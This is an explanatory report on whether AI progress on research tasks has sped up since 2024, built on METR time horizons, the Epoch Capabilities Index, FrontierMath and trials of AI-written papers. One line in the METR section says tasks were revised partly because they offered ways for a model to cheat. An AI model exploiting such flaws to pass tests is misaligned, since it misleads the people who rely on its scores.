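# Whether AI progress on research skills has sped up, and whether the faster rate will last

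## What is measured, and what counts as a speed-up

AI systems do better every year on tests of programming, mathematics and scientific work, and their scores have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The cause matters for forecasts of research automation, in which AI systems do AI research, from assisting people to working without them. Automation will come somewhat sooner than the old trend implied if a new training method gave a one-time boost and progress then returned to its old pace, and much sooner if the pace has risen permanently. If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, the old trend is a poor basis for predicting when automation will arrive.

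AI research takes several skills. A researcher chooses what to study, writes the code for an experiment, runs it, works out why it failed, looks for changes that improve a training method, and sometimes proves a mathematical result. Tests exist for most of these skills, but they are much better for some than for others. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs correctly or whether a modified training method reaches a higher score. The worth of a research question may take years to become clear, and neither of the two main measures scores the choice of question. In practice, "progress on research skills" means progress on the parts of research that people have turned into tests.

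### Reasoning models and what came with them

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning (RL). In the older kind of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In RL it tries a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass certain tests. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

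Long chains of steps take more computation, because the model has to run again for every word or fragment of a word it writes. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Reasoning models use more inference compute by design, and users can increase it by letting a model write for longer or make several attempts.

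Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and with a growing focus on RL at the leading companies. A rise in scores after September 2024 could therefore come from the new method, from the growing amounts of computation that developers put into it, or from the extra work that models do on each task. All three grew over the same months, so the date of the rise cannot separate these explanations. Inference has kept growing since. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year.

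### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

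The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. At the long end, seven problems from the RE-Bench collection each represent eight hours of research engineering in machine learning.

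The next step is to measure how long the tasks take people. The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks with no timed attempts, they estimated the length themselves. Each model tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, where scores are continuous, a pass meant matching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

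The last step for each model is to fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so by that ratio its 80% horizon would be roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

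The researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The slope of the trend line is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too long, but an error by a constant factor raises the whole line without changing its slope. The choice of people to time can also scale the horizons. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If every task length in the study had been five times greater, the doubling time would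 have stayed the same.

An error that varies with task length matters more, because it can produce a false speed-up. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the cause was the time estimates supplied with those problems, which may be too low, especially for the easier ones. That would make the horizons of weaker, earlier models too short and the trend line too steep.

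METR's test suite also has few very long tasks. Its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Globaia reports that METR still treats measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, and models reached that range in spring 2026. A change in the growth rate among the newest models is therefore harder to establish than one in 2024.

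### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then get nearly everything right, so further progress no longer shows in the scores. A harder test replaces the old one, but its scores can't be directly compared with the earlier ones. Understanding AI gives the example of two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and its successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The newer test is clearly harder, but nobody can easily say by how much.

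The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins such tests into one scale. It is a single score per model, estimated from results on many benchmarks, and it works because models overlap: if enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new test is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

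C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how much a small difference in capability changes the score. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on the benchmark with the shallower slope and about 13 on the one with the steeper slope. A large jump in score on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that overall progress has sped up.

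Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. The fit uses no release dates or information about training, so it does not assume in advance that progress is steady or that its rate changes. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a score has no meaning by itself. The same is true of a rate in points per year, but changes in that rate are meaningful because ten points should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

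Scores for the newest models are the least certain. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that interval spans five or six months of progress. One cause is a shortage of hard tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's own use of the method, says most of the benchmarks were below the level of the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

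Anthropic's version, the AECI, also includes the company's unreleased models. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI score can't be compared with its ECI score. With some caution, readers can still compare how much the slope of each trend has changed.

### When a rising line has sped up

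In the debate over AI progress, "acceleration" means that the line showing progress on a logarithmic scale bends upwards. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially and forms a straight line on that scale, which counts as steady progress however dramatic the raw numbers are. METR's horizons, for example, rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, but this growth counts as acceleration only if the doubling time shortened.

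The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale already works like a logarithmic one. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rough conversion, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 130 days.

A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and at 89 days since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6 and 17.

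Yearly factors can mislead, though, because small differences in doubling time produce large differences in the yearly factor. The interval of 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues gave for their trend corresponds to growth of 2.9 to 4.6 times a year. The step from 3.6 to 17 looks like a nearly fivefold speed-up, but the trend line is only 2.2 times as steep (196 divided by 89). The ratio of slopes is the better measure. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic tests for acceleration by splitting the trend at a chosen model, fitting a straight line to each part, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means the trend bends upwards.

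A ratio above 1 can result from different kinds of change. A level jump is a one-off gain, after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. In compounding progress, the rate keeps rising because each gain speeds up the next. The table gives a hypothetical example on the ECI scale. Two of its rates come from Epoch AI: 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for the best reasoning models. The size of the jump and the rate of compounding are invented.

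| Points gained since the change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 6 points a year | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Level jump: 8 points at once, then 6 a year | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| Slope change: 14 points a year | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Compounding: 14 points, then half as much again each year | 14 | 35 | 66.5 |

The three kinds of speed-up produce the same score after one year, but by the third year the level jump gives 26 points and compounding progress gives more than twice as many. A slope ratio can't distinguish them early on either, because a line fitted across a sudden jump is steep even if the pace is the same before and after it.

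On the time-horizon chart, a level jump multiplies the horizon once, a slope change shortens the doubling time to a new fixed value, and compounding keeps shortening the doubling time. If one doubling takes 100 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (90 days, then 81, and so on), the endless series adds up to 1,000 days, so the horizon would become infinite in under three years. No real process does that, so a curve of this type can describe only the period before some limit sets in, though it is still a serious candidate for that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well a hyperbolic curve, which also rises towards infinity at a finite date, a straight line and other curves predicted results left out of the fit.

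### Four explanations

Researchers and commentators explain the faster rise in scores since 2024 in four main ways. The first is that reasoning models caused a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. The second is that the faster rate is a temporary surge. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, expected it to fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable part of spending on computation. The third is that the rate has risen for good, and may keep rising, because AI systems now help build their successors. The main evidence for this view is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in this assessment, AECI scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The fourth is that the gain is limited to well-specified tasks, which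 have a clear goal and a result that can be checked automatically. One reason for this view, given in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, is that METR's test tasks are tidy, isolated projects, unlike most of the work people do.

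## How fast AI has improved at research tasks

Since 2024, AI systems have improved quickly at almost every research task that a computer can score. There are far fewer results for work that only experts can judge, and in the most detailed trial so far, experts rejected both papers that AI agents had written. Most of the tests are too new, or reached their ceiling too soon, to show whether progress has sped up.

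### Engineering and replication

RE-Bench, the set of seven research-engineering problems that METR also uses to measure time horizons, has the most direct human baseline. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as comparing agents with human experts under time limits and scoring the results with a program. Kwa and colleagues counted each problem as an eight-hour task.

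The newest models have time horizons well beyond eight hours. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how its models contribute to their own development, gives METR's figures as 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On METR's fitted curve, both would complete more than half of eight-hour tasks. This is only indirect evidence of how they would perform on RE-Bench, because few of METR's tasks came from it.

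*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests similar skills using 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where contestants build machine-learning models for a given dataset and are ranked on a public leaderboard. *AutoMLGen* (2025) reports that the competitions were chosen from 586 candidates. An agent receives the problem description and the data, and has 24 hours to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. The submission is scored automatically and compared with the leaderboard to determine whether it would have won a medal. In October 2024 the best performer, o1-preview running in an agent framework called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

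A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported that a new agent system had beaten every system in its comparison on every measure, including gold medals. The software around a model, which plans the work and chooses what to try next, may contribute as much to such records as the model itself. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because the benchmark's builders had to re-split the data into training and test sets, so agents and contestants did not face identical tests. Agents may also have seen discussions of old competitions in their training data, a problem that Chan and colleagues investigated.

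Replication tests are closer to research, because the agent has to reproduce a published result. In CORE-Bench, it receives a paper's code and data, reruns the code and checks the findings. Anthropic says AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

PaperBench, from April 2025, is harder because the agent must reproduce the research from scratch. Its builders worked with each paper's original authors on a detailed marking scheme and recruited people to attempt the task as a human baseline (*PaperBench*, 2025, acknowledgements). A language model marks many small items as met or not met, and a weighted sum gives the final score (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). A cheaper version, Code-Dev, checks the code without running it, so a good score there does not show that the agent reproduced the result. The simple agents in the original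 experiments gained little after their first hour. By 2026, agents could keep experiments going for days, as the trial by Kirgis and colleagues shows.

### Making training code faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

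A training run that took an hour with the original code would take 20 minutes at 3x, 15 minutes at the human's 4x, and about 70 seconds at 52x. The rise from 3x to 52x is roughly four doublings in eleven months, or one about every 80 days. Mythos Preview's speed-up is 13 times the human's, but that doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person, because speed-ups multiply. Three separate changes that each make the code about 3.7 times as fast produce 52x together. The total also depends on how much waste the starting code contained, and a person with more than eight hours would presumably get past 4x.

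Even so, the result is strong evidence about one part of research, where the goal is already set, every attempt returns a number within minutes or hours, and a model can make far more attempts than a person. Anthropic calls the task a miniature version of the experimental research loop, and its newest models are far ahead of the human benchmark on it. However, Anthropic used its own test on its own models, and the two published averages are not enough to tell whether the improvement was steady or came mostly with one release.

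### Research mathematics

Mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check some very hard work. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. For human comparison, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that the problems can take experts weeks.

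The same post gives a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, a version of 2025's GPT-5 that uses more computation. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record then rose to 19%, and that GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had scored 98%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which draws on Epoch's data, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September. The best score therefore rose from 13% to 100% in roughly a year.

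However, the test changed between the 38% and 98% scores. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7 others, leaving 43. In the earlier version, a model could have solved a faulty problem correctly and still lost the point, so some of the last jump may come from these changes.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but results on the original set give no sign that this access raised its models' scores. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring in that set, along with their solutions. Its models did worse on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%.

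Solving a problem with a known answer can still differ a good deal from research, where nobody knows the answer, so Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a test from unsolved problems. Bloom keeps a public catalogue of the many hundreds of mathematical questions that Paul Erdős posed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems the catalogue listed as open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

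The model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and concerns the original statement. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and works without internet access or human guidance.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra, which could solve nearly every problem on FrontierMath Tier 4, resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%) at the budget used. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

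Spending more produced more solutions, but with diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost about $20,000. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with GPT-6 Astra, including extra ones with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and these resolved five conjectures. The most famous, a 1931 conjecture by Erdős, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. With powers of two, the largest number is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could not be smaller than this by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any ε > 0, however small, some of these sets have a largest number of at most ε·2^n. The official score excludes this result because the successful attempt in the benchmark run cost $405.

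These scores may understate mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on results not yet in Lean's library. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began. This is a large rise, but the 17 successes came from efforts of very different sizes. Adamczewski and Bloom built the test partly because announcements of this kind leave out the failures, so nobody can work out a success rate from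 them.

The test measures whether a system can answer questions that Erdős asked and Bloom selected. Even a perfect score would not show that the system can find the right question, which is also part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this is often harder.

### Research without a fixed score

Most AI research can't be scored with a proof checker or a stopwatch. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and measure little of the ability to generate research ideas or decide which to pursue. Some developers have tried to fill the gap by sending AI-written papers to conferences. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a 2025 workshop, and one of them scored above the threshold for acceptance. However, acceptance is a noisy signal. NeurIPS, a leading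 machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that, based on those results, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables and spreadsheets is given data it can't handle reliably. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and an original author then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

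The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing, and access to the web. They could hand work to other agents and request reviews of their drafts from several AI tools. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research.

The original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had started well, with hypotheses resembling the authors' own early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and, with more than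 100 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind would work.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to start again, but they only narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents' engineering was much better. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question on engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The group came closer on the papers themselves, with a median estimate of 30% for a "weak accept" or better.

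Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the graders criticized basic matters such as the choice of data, and a second model had similar problems. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question in OpenAI's own agent software, it also produced weak experiments and no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the earlier agent, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. However, it used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

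Anthropic reports a much better result on an open research problem. Its agents had to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could see whether each idea had helped. The agents in the NeurIPS trial, by contrast, had only reviews to go on, with no score to show whether a direction was worth another three days.

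Anthropic has also measured research judgement, the skill the NeurIPS agents lacked. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. Several models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also told how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had gone wrong, a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgement than they do.

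### Why few of these tests show a change of rate

To show that progress has sped up, a test needs several scores from before the suspected change and several from after it. Most research tests began too late to have the earlier scores. MLE-bench came out a month after o1-preview, which set the benchmark's first record. PaperBench followed in April 2025, the published figures for Anthropic's training-code task begin in May 2025, and the Erdős set dates from August 2026. The NeurIPS trial provides only one observation, from one summer.

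Researchers often learn little from running older models on a newer test, because weaker models tend to score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge the best current ones. Four of the first five models on the Erdős set scored exactly zero, so the results can't be used to rank those four or to measure how fast one improved on another.

The opposite problem arises when models do well. Models saturated CORE-Bench after fifteen months, and FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from 13% to 100% in about a year. Near the top of the scale, a single answer can greatly change the estimated rate of progress. If Epoch's ECI formula is applied to the Tier 4 scores as though the problems had stayed the same, the step from 38% to 98% represents about three times as much added capability as the step from 13% to 38%. That looks like a sharp acceleration, but the revised test has only 41 private problems,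 so a score of 98% means one mistake. With two mistakes the ratio would be about two and a half, and with none it would be infinite.

Scores in the middle of the range are more useful, though a small test makes them noisy. On 48 problems, a score of about one third has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The rise from 31% to 38% on the original Tier 4 could therefore be chance, and any estimate of the pace of progress between those two models would be mostly guesswork.

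For this reason, the dispute over acceleration depends on the general measures. The ECI can keep tracking progress after one test saturates, METR's tasks suit both very weak and very strong models, and both measures cover the period before September 2024. But they mix research with other skills, so a model can gain points on the ECI or lengthen its time horizon without getting better at choosing an experiment or abandoning a bad idea.

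## The view that progress stepped up once, with reasoning models

The simplest form of this view, in which progress returned to its old rate after a one-time jump, does not fit the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting models without reasoning training and another to record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. If progress had then continued at the slower rate, the record would have been about 148 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

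In the version worth defending, therefore, progress both jumped and sped up in 2024, then continued at the faster rate. This is a more modest claim than its rivals because it requires only one change in how developers train models and no further acceleration. The evidence comes mostly from trend lines that Epoch AI and METR have fitted, which agree much more on whether progress sped up than on when or by how much.

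### The first estimate of a break

Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The index normally leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores. To reach further back, Epoch AI relaxed both rules, accepting early models with three scores. It then kept only the 17 models that had set a new record.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines with different slopes to these points, requiring them to meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and, for each, found the slopes that minimized the squared errors. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

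A bent line will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two lines with AIC and BIC, standard measures of fit that include a penalty for each extra number. The bent line scored better on both, by margins equivalent to odds of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, allowing repeats. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These results make a bend more likely than a straight line, but far from certain.

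The size and date of the speed-up are much less clear. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Part of the uncertainty comes from the earliest models, because the slow part of the line depends heavily on a few imprecise scores. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. In a summary of the analysis, Epoch AI advised caution with any estimate from before 2023.

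The same method puts the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, when the trend line becomes 40% steeper. This speed-up is smaller than the one on the other measure, and it comes a month after o1-preview rather than five months before.

### METR's doubling times

METR has published doubling times for three periods, using two versions of its test suite. For the newer version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or ways for a model to cheat. The figures in brackets are METR's uncertainty intervals.

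| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both versions, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, as expected if progress has sped up. On the original tasks, the line since 2024 is 80% steeper than the line for the whole period, a larger difference than the 40% that Epoch AI found. Much of the gap between the two figures is probably because a line that begins in January 2024 includes the jump that reasoning models brought, which makes it steeper.

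Comparing two reasoning models from 2025 gives a rough estimate of the pace without the jump. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days. The estimate is crude, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Still, a doubling time of 113 days is longer than 89 days and much shorter than 196, which is about what we would expect if progress jumped and then continued at a faster rate than before.

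The change from 109 to 89 days shows how much these figures depend on the test. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models and changed almost nothing else, yet the trend since 2024 became about 23% steeper. It steepened because the older models' horizons mostly went down and the newer ones' went up. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while o3's rose by 29%, GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

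Two models illustrate the effect. On the original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. The new estimates are 3.6 and 214 minutes. The models came out 640 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 159 days by the original estimates and every 109 days by the new ones. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest any models from before 2023 and used the old estimates for them in both versions.

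METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers the new suite an improvement overall. It also moved its tests to different software, which had a smaller effect on average, although GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the move. A more serious weakness is that METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and errors in them would affect almost only the newest models' results, which can change the slope of the trend.

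The speed-up appears in both versions of the suite, but the line since 2024 is either 1.8 or 2.2 times as steep as the long-run trend, depending on the set of tasks. Nobody can say with confidence which set better represents research work.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's first analysis compared only a straight line and a bent one, though a smoothly accelerating curve might have fitted better than either. Epoch AI widened the comparison to eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026.

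It used four measures of capability.

| Measure | What goes into it | First fit uses data up to | Clear speed-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Results from many benchmarks, for models since March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 results, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Answers to individual questions from several sets, including FrontierMath | September 2024 | Yes |
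| WeirdML V2 index | Accuracy of programs that models write for classification problems | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI built the last two indices for this study, using the same kind of formula as the ECI but applying it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. WeirdML needed an adjustment because a program can get some answers right by guessing, and because some questions have a ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI rescaled each result like this:

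adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

Negative scores count as zero. For example, on a question where guessing gives 50% accuracy and the ceiling is 90%, an accuracy of 70% becomes 0.5 because it is halfway between the two.

The simplest of the eight curves is a single straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time. The second is a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with no requirement that they meet. The third is a line that may bend once, if the improvement in fit justifies it. The other five all bend smoothly upwards, by increasing amounts. The gentlest adds a logarithmic term, and after it come a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The steepest is the hyperbola

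y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which goes to infinity at the date t₀. METR's horizons are already on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

For the ECI, Epoch AI tested the curves with a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted each curve to models up to June 2024, used it to predict the scores of later models, and measured the errors. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and made new predictions, and repeated this until the data ran out. Epoch AI measured errors at several distances, from the next model alone to a full year ahead, but its main test was six months ahead. The winning curve had the smallest typical error (root mean square error) at that distance.

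This is a harder test than fitting past data. A curve with many adjustable numbers can fit all the chance variation in old data, and it will then usually predict badly. The test also resembles how forecasters use a trend line, which is to estimate what will happen next year.

Epoch AI checked whether the answer depended on how it prepared the data. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the record into a value for every day, because companies now release models more often, and many small releases can look like faster progress even if the record is rising no faster. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. Epoch AI also removed single models or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

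Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures with a speed-up. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep as the other. This is the best single piece of evidence for a step up in 2024. It is weaker evidence against smooth acceleration, because several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure taken alone, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate.

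Also, none of the eight curves could bend in 2024 and then bend again, and the smooth ones could only bend upwards. None therefore had the shape of a trend that sped up in 2024 and started to slow in early 2026, so the result is only weak evidence against the argument that the faster rate must fall back.

WeirdML V2 is the exception among the four measures, because a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of a speed-up. It is arguably among the closest of the four to everyday AI research, since the model has to write machine-learning code that works on unfamiliar data. A computer scores the results, so vague goals or human judges can't explain the exception.

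Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on these conditions, so it may have raised scores less on this test than on others. If that is right, some of the speed-up elsewhere comes from models getting better at long sessions in which they can run code, look things up and try again. Research is normally done under those conditions, so the gain would still be useful, but it would be narrower than a rise in general ability.

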